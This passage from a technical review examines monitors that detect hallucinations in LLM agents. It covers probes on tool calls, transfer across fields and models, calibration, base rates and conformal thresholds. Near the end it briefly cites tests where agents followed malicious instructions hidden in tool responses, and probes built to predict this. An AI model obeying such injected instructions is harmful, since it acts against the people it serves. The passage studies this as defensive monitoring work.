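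This reward concerns the answer the model has just given. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains an agent to predict whether the whole run will succeed, which would be more useful for deciding whether to let it continue.

### Probes for wrong tool calls

A probe can check a tool call after the model has written it but before the harness sends it. Qi and colleagues' probes detected conflict with a model's tool habits. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes directly on right and wrong calls. These probes read the model's last layer at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. A call counted as hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differed from those in the reference call.

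The tools covered general calculation, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. The health tools did things like calculate body mass index, so they were much simpler than a hospital's record system. The probes were right 86% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for Qwen-7B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Those accuracies overstate how well the probes worked. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe caught only 53% of the hallucinated calls. For Qwen-7B, 83% of the calls were sound, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been more accurate than the probe. The researchers set aside only a fifth of the 2,411 calls for testing, but the detailed results for two of the models cover all of them, so those results may include calls that the probes were trained on.

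Asking the model for the tool call three times and comparing the results was 94% to 95% accurate, with almost no false alarms. This method caught 79% of the hallucinated calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama, where the probe caught 61%. The probe caught more only for Qwen, with 62% against 45%. The probe's main advantage is speed, since it needs no extra model calls.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had better results. It tested probes on 18 open models with 750 requests each, but excluded models that made too many errors from the analysis. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked best in the middle to late layers. The probes also caught calls with a plausible but wrong value, which a check against the tool's schema would miss. Token probabilities alone had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion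 parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

Even these probes raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the errors, they flagged about 34% of correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe on one of the largest models would flag 90 of the wrong calls and about 306 correct ones. A harness could run a second automatic check on all 396, but few hospitals could have a pharmacist review them all.

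## Whether a monitor built in one field works in another

Training a monitor takes many labelled examples, and a hospital or a bank would have to pay experts to label its own. It would be cheaper to train one monitor on general questions, where labels are plentiful, and use it everywhere. Test results seem to conflict, since some monitors do no better than guessing in a new field while others perform almost as well as before. Much of the disagreement arises because other things changed along with the field, such as the form of the answers or the model being monitored.

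### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

Suppose a monitor gives each run a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.5. These invented scores show two ways it could fail in a new field:

| | Sound runs | Hallucinated runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.9 | 1 |
| New field, threshold misplaced | 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.95 | 1 |
| New field, ranking lost | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.5 |

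A monitor built in one field may flag every run in another, perhaps because unfamiliar vocabulary raises all its scores. If the hallucinated runs still score higher than the rest, raising the threshold, for example to 0.8, fixes the problem. If they don't, no threshold separates them from the rest, and the monitor needs new training or a different signal.

AUROC distinguishes these failures because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Many studies instead report F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS/(P + S). Either failure can lower F1, which also changes with the base rate.

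### Hallucination neurons in six fields

The broadest evidence against transfer comes from Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They built monitors from individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, and gave each neuron a score for each question:

score = the neuron's activation × the length of its output weight vector

A neuron scores high if it is strongly active and has a large influence on the model's later layers. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the useful ones. The classifier uses a weighted sum of the scores to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining neurons, 71 of them for one model on general questions, are the "hallucination neurons".

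Vaddi and Vaddi trained a classifier in each of six fields for each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every classifier in all six fields. These are the average AUROCs:

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
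| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The monitors averaged 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields, with a large drop for all five models. The code classifiers barely worked even on code, so their scores could not fall much. Excluding code, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59. Monitors moved to a new field lose most of their ability to rank cases, so a new threshold would not fix them.

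Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields. But their fields also differ in the task and the form of the answer:

| Field | Task | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Answer trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Identify what a court held | Five options |
| Finance | Label the sentiment of a sentence | Three labels |
| Science | Answer school science questions | Four options |
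| Morals | Judge whether an action is acceptable | Two labels |
| Code | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | Two labels |

In the finance tests, any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company as positive has misread its tone, but it hasn't invented a figure or a source. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a monitor could catch a false revenue figure.

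Fixed labels also give the classifier a possible shortcut. Suppose a model is usually right when it answers "negative" but often wrong when it answers "positive". Neurons that only encode the answer "positive" would then predict errors in the sentiment task but be useless elsewhere. The shortcut could also produce scores well below 0.5, such as the 0.21 for one model's code classifier on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that the same neurons mark errors in one field and correct answers in another, but the transfer scores fit both explanations.

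Classifiers transferred best between law and science, averaging about 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the other pairs. The researchers suggest this is because both fields need structured reasoning, but the question format could also explain it, since only these two fields use multiple-choice questions. A shared format isn't always enough, because morals and code also share one and transfer between them was close to chance. However, the code classifiers were weak, which makes that pair a poor test.

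Two further results weaken the claim about separate mechanisms. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same field with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Different sets of neurons are therefore weak evidence of different causes. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons seem to signal errors without causing them.

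### A text classifier that flagged everything

Monitors that read text instead of activations can fail just as badly. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a general benchmark. The classifier reads a question, a source and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is hallucinated. It reached an F1 of 0.915 on new HaluEval examples but only 0.517 on 106 biomedical claims from SciFact.

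The classifier's F1 of 0.517 is no better than that of a monitor that flags every claim. About 35% of the claims were false, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.349, a sensitivity of 1 and the same F1. The AUROC also fell from 0.977 to 0.515, which means the classifier ranked false claims above true ones barely better than chance.

The two datasets again differed in more than their field. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated answers, while the biomedical set pairs scientific claims with published abstracts. On HaluEval's question-answering task, hiding the source lowered the classifier's F1 only from 0.97 to 0.96. Chundru and Biswas suggest that many of the invented answers look implausible even without the source. A classifier that learned to spot such answers would have learned little about comparing a claim with its evidence, which the biomedical task requires. On summaries,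 however, the classifier did rely on the source, and hiding it lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73.

The researchers then retrained three classifiers on 484 of the biomedical claims:

| Starting model | AUROC on biomedical claims |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa already trained on HaluEval | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical papers | 0.808 |

Training on biomedical text helped far more than training on general hallucination detection. But 484 examples may have been too few for DeBERTa, which had also failed on HaluEval when trained on 2,100 examples. The exact scores are uncertain too, because there were only 106 test claims.

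MedGemma's medical training did not make it a better judge of clinical agents than Gemma 3, possibly because a large general model already knows medical vocabulary. A small classifier has to learn that vocabulary, so medical training may help it more.

### Probes that kept working

Other monitors have transferred well. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor in which a separate model reads a news article followed by a summary sentence, and a probe on that model's activations predicts whether the article supports the sentence. Probes trained on one of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, lost little accuracy on the other, but the F1 of a monitor that counted words in the sentence missing from the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

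This was a small step, because both collections are news and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the false sentences for both from the same instructions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's inventions. Subtler errors, in which the false sentence logically contradicted a story, were harder to detect. An example is a bald character going for a haircut. Even a probe trained on such stories reached only 0.75, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 on news. Training the reading model on 1,000 correct stories and then retraining the probe raised this to 0.89. As with PubMedBERT, the monitor improved when its underlying model had been trained on more text of the right kind.

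A wider test comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their probes score each token as the model writes, looking for invented names, dates and citations. For training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check the entities in each answer. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where the adapted probe also makes small trainable changes to the model itself:

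| Test questions | Simple probe | Adapted probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, long answers | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| Medical, long answers | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 |
| Mathematics | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The probes did as well on medical questions as on general ones, although they weren't trained on the medical set. But the training questions already covered many topics, including science and court cases, so the test doesn't show that a probe trained only on law would work in medicine. The labels are also imperfect, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the adapted probe still missed 29% of the invented entities in the medical answers.

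Answer length mattered more than subject. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. This supports the suspicion that answer format caused part of the drop in the neuron study. It also suggests that trivia is a poor choice for training a monitor of an agent's long reports, even though it is much easier to label.

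### Moving a probe to another model

A hospital may also replace the model behind its agent, and two studies appear to disagree about how well probes work across models. Obeso and colleagues tested probes from five models on text that the other models had written, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. In a pilot for *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three kinds of probe worked well on the model they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other two models.

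The two methods differ in which model's activations the probe reads. Suppose someone trains a probe on Llama and wants to check an answer that Qwen wrote. Obeso and colleagues would pass Qwen's answer through Llama, so the probe would still read Llama's activations. Deng and colleagues applied the probe directly to Qwen's activations. Models organise their activations differently, so a value that helps to reveal an error in Llama may mean something unrelated in Qwen, even when both models' activation vectors have the same length.

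A hospital that switches models could therefore train a new probe, or keep running the old model and its probe alongside the new model to check its output. The second option may work poorly if the new model is much stronger. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models worked better, and that text from larger models was harder to judge, perhaps because a smaller model can't recognise some of the facts as true.

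Deng and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed the task, training probes on six benchmarks and testing them on a seventh. Ordinary probes averaged 0.64 to 0.68 in this test, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 on an unseen family of models. Probes can keep some of their ranking ability on a new task, but too little to be of much use alone.

CHORD, the detector developed by Deng and colleagues, did better on both tests. It learns from relations between activations across layers and tokens, and its training procedure temporarily sets some models aside and uses them for practice. It averaged 0.80 on unseen model families and 0.78 on unseen benchmarks, while the best method that needs no training averaged 0.72 on both. Deng and colleagues did not change the model and the benchmark at the same time. Both would change if a bank adopted a hospital's monitor for a different agent.

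### When base rates decide the result

To test whether a threshold chosen in one area works in others, *HalluScan* took the threshold with the best F1 in one area and applied it in the rest, using six detection methods and four small models. The table gives the average F1 and base rate for each area. The last row shows what a monitor would score by flagging every answer, and is not from the study.

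| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5%) | Open questions (74%) | Science (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Hallucinations are so common in both science and open questions that the thresholds with the best F1 flag almost every answer, and flagging every answer would have scored even higher. This is why thresholds seem to transfer perfectly between the two fields. Where only 2.5% of answers are hallucinated, the same thresholds produce far more false alarms than correct detections. *HalluScan* concludes that base rates explain this pattern more than the detection methods do.

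These base rates describe specific test sets, not science or common sense in general. The "science" questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The "commonsense" questions come from ARC-Challenge, the same school science test that Vaddi and Vaddi call "science". A hospital therefore can't assume that a benchmark's base rate applies to its own work just because the benchmark's label seems to fit.

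When models rated their own answers, the AUROC was similar on science questions (0.71) and commonsense questions (0.72), even though the hallucination rates were very different. A monitor using this method would therefore mainly need a new threshold to move between the two. The commonsense figure could easily be wrong, though, because it is based on only five hallucinations among 200 answers. On open questions the AUROC was only 0.56, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

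*HalluScan* also reports that three of the six methods gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. With their scores reversed, all three were still close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.53, so they had almost no ranking ability to transfer to another field.

### Mapping where one agent fails

Another approach is to learn where a particular agent goes wrong instead of seeking a universal monitor. In *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by measuring one model's semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, on six topics, including health, law and fiction. The typical entropy differed between topics, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. Semantic entropy could still rank answers well within a topic.

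Their system, HalMit, first maps the agent's weak points in one field:

1. Other models send the agent questions about the field.
2. GPT-4 judges the answers, and a person reviews the verdicts it is unsure of.
3. HalMit stores each question that led to a hallucination.
4. It then writes related questions, which may be more specific, more general or about something similar. From a question about whether people landed on the moon in 1969, for example, it might go on to ask which technologies made the landing possible.
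5. It learns which kinds of question make the agent's answers more uncertain, and stops when more than 60% of the answers are hallucinated.

After that, HalMit compares each new request with the stored ones. If several stored requests are very similar to the new one, it warns of a likely hallucination. Otherwise, it measures the semantic entropy of the agent's answers and raises an alarm if the entropy is higher than for the closest stored request.

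Liu and colleagues tested HalMit with two Llama models on two medical topics, on New York City and on modern history. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, which was 0 to 0.06 higher than SelfCheckGPT's, a method that compares repeated answers. The labels are crude because an answer counted as hallucinated if too few of its words matched the reference, so a correct answer in different words could be labelled a hallucination.

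HalMit needs no access to the model's internals, and it can warn before the agent acts when a request resembles the stored ones. But that warning depends only on the request. HalMit would give the same warning for two nearly identical requests to check and replace potassium, even if one run went well and the other failed because the laboratory search returned nothing. The map also covers only one agent in one field, so a hospital that changed the model or its tools might have to make a new map. If the agent places orders, the hospital would have to do the mapping on a copy of the record system.

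### How much of this applies to agents

Most of this evidence concerns question answering. Even HalMit's agents only retrieved text and answered questions. xLAM, one of CHORD's seven benchmarks, is the closest test to an agent's work because it has models write tool calls. On xLAM, CHORD had an AUROC of 0.86 for model families absent from its training data, compared with 0.74 for the best method that needs no training. But CHORD was trained on tool calls from other models, so the result shows transfer between models, not from one field's tools to another's.

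Signals that need no training can also vary in strength between agents' tasks, as stated confidence did between research and coding.

A new field usually brings new tools, a different harness and a different base rate. A bank that adopts a hospital's monitor should therefore first label some of its own agent's runs and measure the monitor's AUROC on them. If the monitor still ranks those runs well, the bank can keep it and set a new threshold, but changing the threshold won't help if the ranking is poor.

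## Setting an alarm threshold for each field

A bank whose monitor still ranks runs well must decide which scores raise an alarm. It can turn the scores into probabilities and weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed hallucination. Or it can decide what share of hallucinations the monitor may miss and set the threshold to stay within that limit. Both approaches need labelled runs, and the rarer hallucinations are, the more runs the bank has to label.

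### Measuring calibration

Suppose a monitor gives each of 200 runs one of three scores, and experts then label the runs:

| Score | Runs | Hallucinated | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 points |
| 40% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 20 points |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 30 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Here it is (100 × 5 + 60 × 20 + 40 × 30)/200, or 14.5 percentage points. If the scores vary continuously, the evaluator first sorts them into bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests also looking at the largest gap when the use is high-risk. This is good advice for monitors because few runs get high scores, so those runs have little weight in the average.

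The Brier score is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, counting a hallucinated run as 1 and a sound run as 0. A run with a score of 80% adds 0.04 if it is hallucinated and 0.64 if it is sound. The monitor's Brier score is 0.153, and it would fall to 0.122 if the monitor reported the observed rates. Recalibration can't remove the remaining 0.122, because it comes from hallucinated and sound runs that share the same score.

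A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. If this one gave all 200 runs the overall rate of 18.5%, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.151, clearly worse than 0.122.

Calibration also depends on the runs in the test. The six judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* had ECEs between 0.03 and 0.19, but roughly two-thirds of the runs contained a planted error. In a hospital where 1% of runs contain an error, the judges' scores could be far too high. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found ECEs from 0.05 to 0.61 when six open models extracted data, answered questions and classified text. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

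### Turning scores into probabilities

Three common methods recalibrate a monitor's scores using labelled runs. Two of them work on the logit of a score p, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit back into a probability.

| Method | New probability | What it assumes | Labelled data needed |
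|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | All scores are too extreme, or too cautious, by the same factor | Least, with one number to fit |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | A straight line links the score's logit to the true one | Little, with two numbers to fit |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | A higher score never means a lower risk | Most, roughly 1,000 examples or more |

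Temperature scaling can't correct the example monitor's scores. A temperature of 2 lowers the 80% score to 67%, but it raises the 40% score to 45%, further from the observed 20%. The scores are all too high, so they need a shift as well as a change of scale. Platt scaling with a = 0.82 and b = −1.13 changes them to 5%, 19% and 50%, almost exactly the observed rates.

Isotonic regression would match the observed rates exactly, but it would also reproduce any chance variation in them. If the top group had 4 runs instead of 40, one more hallucination would raise its estimated probability by 25 points. The number of hallucinations also matters, since 1,000 runs at a 1% base rate contain only about ten.

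None of these methods can restore a lost ranking. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a keep the scores in the same order, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores into ties.

The best calibration method depends on the task. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for classifying images and documents. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective for code changes, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar results. A method's settings may not carry over between tasks either. *BALAR* (2026) tests agents that ask questions before they answer. The best temperatures were all above 1 on medical cases, where the agents were overconfident, and all below 1 on another benchmark, where they were underconfident. A temperature fitted to one would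 therefore have worsened calibration on the other.

### What the base rate does to precision

Let s be a monitor's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and π the base rate. Out of N runs, πN are hallucinated, and the monitor flags sπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N of the sound runs. This gives:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Ghafouri calculated this for the strongest of the clinical judges, which had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate that rounds to 3%. A rate of 2.6% reproduces the published precision. For 10,000 runs, the numbers are:

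| Base rate | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 of 100 | 257 of 9,900 | 25% |
| 5% | 425 of 500 | 247 of 9,500 | 63% |

For half of the alarms to be right at a 1% base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Measuring a rate that low takes many correct runs. The study had 193, and the monitor raised false alarms on five of them (2.6%). With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 6%, so the precision at a 1% base rate could be anywhere from 13% to 50%.

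The false-alarm rate must also be measured in the same unit as the alarms that staff handle. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that checks every step and has a 5% false-alarm rate per step. If the false alarms are independent, it will flag 40% of sound ten-step runs.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A probability that was right in one field will be wrong in another if the base rate differs. If nothing else differs, a simple correction fixes it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Bayes' rule gives:

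odds of hallucination given the score = (how much likelier the score is in hallucinated runs than in sound ones) × odds at the base rate

The first factor describes the monitor and stays the same, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds.

Suppose a monitor calibrated at a 10% base rate gives a run a score of 50%, or odds of 1, in a new field where the base rate is 1%. The base-rate odds are 1/9 in the old field and 1/99 in the new one, so the correction multiplies the score's odds by 1/11. The corrected odds are 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts ln 11, or about 2.4, from every score. This is Platt scaling with a = 1. Temperature scaling can't reproduce it because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged at any temperature.

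The correction fails if hallucinated or sound runs score differently in the new field than in the original one. For example, a bank's agent may hallucinate mostly by attaching real figures to the wrong company, and a monitor trained to detect invented laboratory values may give those runs low scores. Unfamiliar vocabulary may also raise the scores of sound runs. Either problem changes the first factor, and measuring the change requires labelled runs from the new field.

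Someone also has to estimate the new base rate. If a bank finds three hallucinations in 300 runs, its estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The corrected probability for that score of 50% could then be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives a run a probability p of containing a hallucination. Flagging the run wastes C_alarm if it is sound, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm. Letting it through costs C_miss if it is hallucinated, for an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

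p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

For a drug order, a false alarm may take up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, while a miss could injure a patient. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every order with a probability of hallucination above 1/51, or about 2%. For a market summary that an analyst will check anyway, a miss might be only three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 25%. If a program trades on the summary automatically, a miss is worse and the threshold should be lower. One field can therefore need several thresholds, depending on how the agent's output is used.

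The formula needs calibrated probabilities, so the base-rate correction matters here. The hospital's 2% threshold corresponds to an original score of 18% from the monitor calibrated at 10%. If the hospital applied the 2% threshold to uncorrected scores, it would also flag every order scoring between 2% and 18%.

The formula also assumes that a review always catches the error. Suppose pharmacists catch only half of the hallucinations in the orders they review, and each review costs the same whether or not they catch one. Reviewing an order is then worthwhile only if the chance that it contains a hallucination is above 4%, because the review prevents half as much harm on average.

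### Putting a limit on missed hallucinations

People may disagree about what a patient's injury costs, but agree that a monitor should miss no more than 5% of hallucinations. Conformal risk control sets a threshold to meet such a limit, and it doesn't need calibrated scores. For a tolerated miss rate a, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled hallucinations and record the monitor's score for each.
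2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = a(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every run that scores at or above it.

With 99 hallucinations and a limit of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new hallucination is equally likely to land in any of n + 1 positions in the sorted list, and the monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest k. The chance of a miss is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than a.

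With fewer than 19 labelled hallucinations, k is zero for a 5% limit, and the monitor would have to flag every run. If 1% of runs contain a hallucination, finding 19 means labelling about 1,900 runs.

*CARE* (2026) uses a more general form of the rule to control hallucinations in medical summaries. It gives each labelled document a loss from 0 to 1, adds one imaginary document with a loss of 1, and chooses a threshold that keeps the average loss within the limit. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this gives the same threshold as the four steps above.

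The guarantee requires the labelled hallucinations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A random sample of runs from the same agent, with the same tools and mix of tasks, meets this condition. Using only hallucinations that the monitor found would violate it, because those have high scores. The threshold would then be too high, and the monitor would keep missing hallucinations with lower scores.

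*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the guarantee also holds only on average, over both the new runs and the sample used to set the threshold. If many hospitals each set a threshold using 19 hallucinations, their miss rates would average 5%, but about 14% of the hospitals would have a miss rate above 10%. The guarantee also covers all types of error together, not each type separately. If misreported values made up 5% of a hospital's hallucinations, the monitor could miss all of them and still stay within the limit.

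A hospital can instead require 95% confidence that its own miss rate is within the 5% limit. If it sets the threshold at the lowest score among n hallucinations, it needs n to be at least 59. If the true miss rate at that threshold were above 5%, the chance that all n had scored at least that high would be less than 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Gao derives the same number for false alarms, where the examples are sound runs, which are much easier to collect.

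| Tolerated miss rate | Hallucinations needed, on average | Hallucinations needed, 95% confidence | Labelled runs at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 900 or 2,900 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,900 or 5,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,900 or 29,900 |

Neither version limits false alarms. A monitor with a poor ranking will meet the limit on misses by flagging nearly everything. The simple rule can't control precision either, because precision can go up or down as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to measures like this, if there are enough labelled examples for the number of thresholds considered.

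### One threshold or several

Suppose 70% of a company's hallucinations occur in medical work and 30% in finance, and that a monitor using the same threshold for both misses 2% of the medical ones and 12% of the financial ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. This meets the company's 5% limit, but the miss rate for finance staff is more than twice what they were promised. If the proportions reverse, the overall miss rate rises to 9%, even though the monitor performs as before in each field.

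*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on multiple-choice questions. The models could decline to answer when unsure, which is equivalent to an alarm that withholds the answer. When the mix of questions changed moderately, a single threshold let errors exceed the limit in up to 47% of trials.

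The obvious remedy is to set a threshold for each field, which requires labelled hallucinations from every field. The company needs more per field if it wants 95% confidence that all its thresholds are sound at once. With five fields, a standard correction divides the 5% risk of error by five, so each threshold needs 99% confidence. For a 5% miss rate, this raises the number of hallucinations required from 59 to 90 per field, or 450 in total.

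Salem and colleagues reduce this burden by arranging the groups in a tree, with one threshold for all questions at the top, then thresholds for broad groups, then thresholds for narrow ones. A question starts at the narrowest group with a valid threshold. If its score doesn't pass there, it moves up to the next group, and the model declines to answer if the score passes none of the thresholds. Groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples don't get a threshold.

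On one of the two question sets, this method kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder set, one of these models declined every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly. The gain on the first set came from grouping questions by difficulty, since without those groups the violation rate was 11%, the same as with a single threshold. A hospital that sets one threshold for "medicine" may therefore still have too many misses on its hardest cases.

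Thresholds for other groupings can carry over better than thresholds for fields. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set separate thresholds for different kinds of tool-call argument, using three sets of tools, and tested them on a fourth set with different tools and argument names. In these tests, which involved attacks on agents, the separate thresholds kept violations within a 2% limit in all 24 conditions, while a pooled threshold did so in 12. However, when the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording, which the detector relied on, a threshold carried over from the original tests exceeded the limit.

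A field with little data can also reuse part of another field's calibration. A bank with 20 labelled hallucinations could keep the slope a from the hospital's Platt scaling and fit only the shift b. This assumes that the same rise in the score multiplies the odds of a hallucination by the same factor in finance as in medicine, which the bank can't check well with so few examples.

### When the field is unknown or changing

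A general assistant may not know whether a request is medical or financial. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a request belongs to each field, and weight the labelled examples by those probabilities. If a request has a 70% estimated probability of being medical, the medical examples get 70% of the weight in setting its threshold. When they used this to detect hallucinations in short answers, sensitivity stayed close to the target as the mix of fields changed. With a standard threshold, it drifted. The method can't help with a field that has no labelled examples.

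Mistakes by the classifier weaken any promise about a particular field. Manoharan (2026), in *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, works out by how much for a search system, where the error is returning documents from the wrong field. Let a be the limit within the group that the classifier assigns to a field, ρ the share of the field's requests that it sends elsewhere, and π the share of the group that belongs to other fields. The error rate for the field is then at most:

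(1 − ρ) × a/(1 − π) + ρ

With a limit of 5%, ρ at 3% and π at 4%, the bound is about 8%. If the classifier misroutes 10% of a field's requests, no threshold can bring the bound below 10%. Still, the per-field limits held in all 1,000 of Manoharan's resampled tests, while the worst field exceeded its limit every time when the threshold controlled only the average. The hardest fields need loose limits. For example, where the uncontrolled rate of wrong-field documents was 63%, the method could guarantee only that the rate would be no higher than 40%.

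A bank may have many requests from its own field but no labels for them. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to tell the old field's requests from the new one's, then give more weight to the old labelled examples that look most like the new field. If a new request resembles none of those examples, ordinary weighting has almost no relevant data and accepts every possible answer. They avoid this by capping the new request's weight. On multiple-choice questions, their method came closer to its target than the standard method did, especially when the subjects differed a lot.

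This method assumes that similar requests carry the same risk in both fields. The base-rate correction instead assumes that hallucinated runs get similar scores in both fields, and that sound runs do too. If a hospital's laboratory server starts to fail more often, doctors' requests look the same but more of the answers are wrong. Reweighting by request would miss this change, while the base-rate correction might still work if the new failures resemble the old ones.

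### Where thresholds fail

Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new data. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's response. This is a different problem from hallucination, but the statistical questions are the same. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. On another benchmark, Gao had 23 independent sound cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao chose not to set a threshold.

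Some limits are mathematical. Suppose an agent is wrong in 24% of cases, and a firm wants errors in at most 10% of the answers it lets through. Even a perfect monitor, which flags only wrong answers, has to flag a certain share x. The errors that remain are 24% − x, and they can make up at most 10% of the remaining answers, so 0.24 − x ≤ 0.10(1 − x). In general, for an error rate μ and a target α, Kotte proves that:

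x ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Here the monitor must flag at least 15.6% of all answers, and a real monitor would have to flag more. A firm can calculate this minimum from the agent's error rate before it builds a monitor. If the minimum is more than its staff can review, the firm needs a better agent or a looser target.

Kotte also moved thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the error rate in the new data was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result did no better in these cases, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

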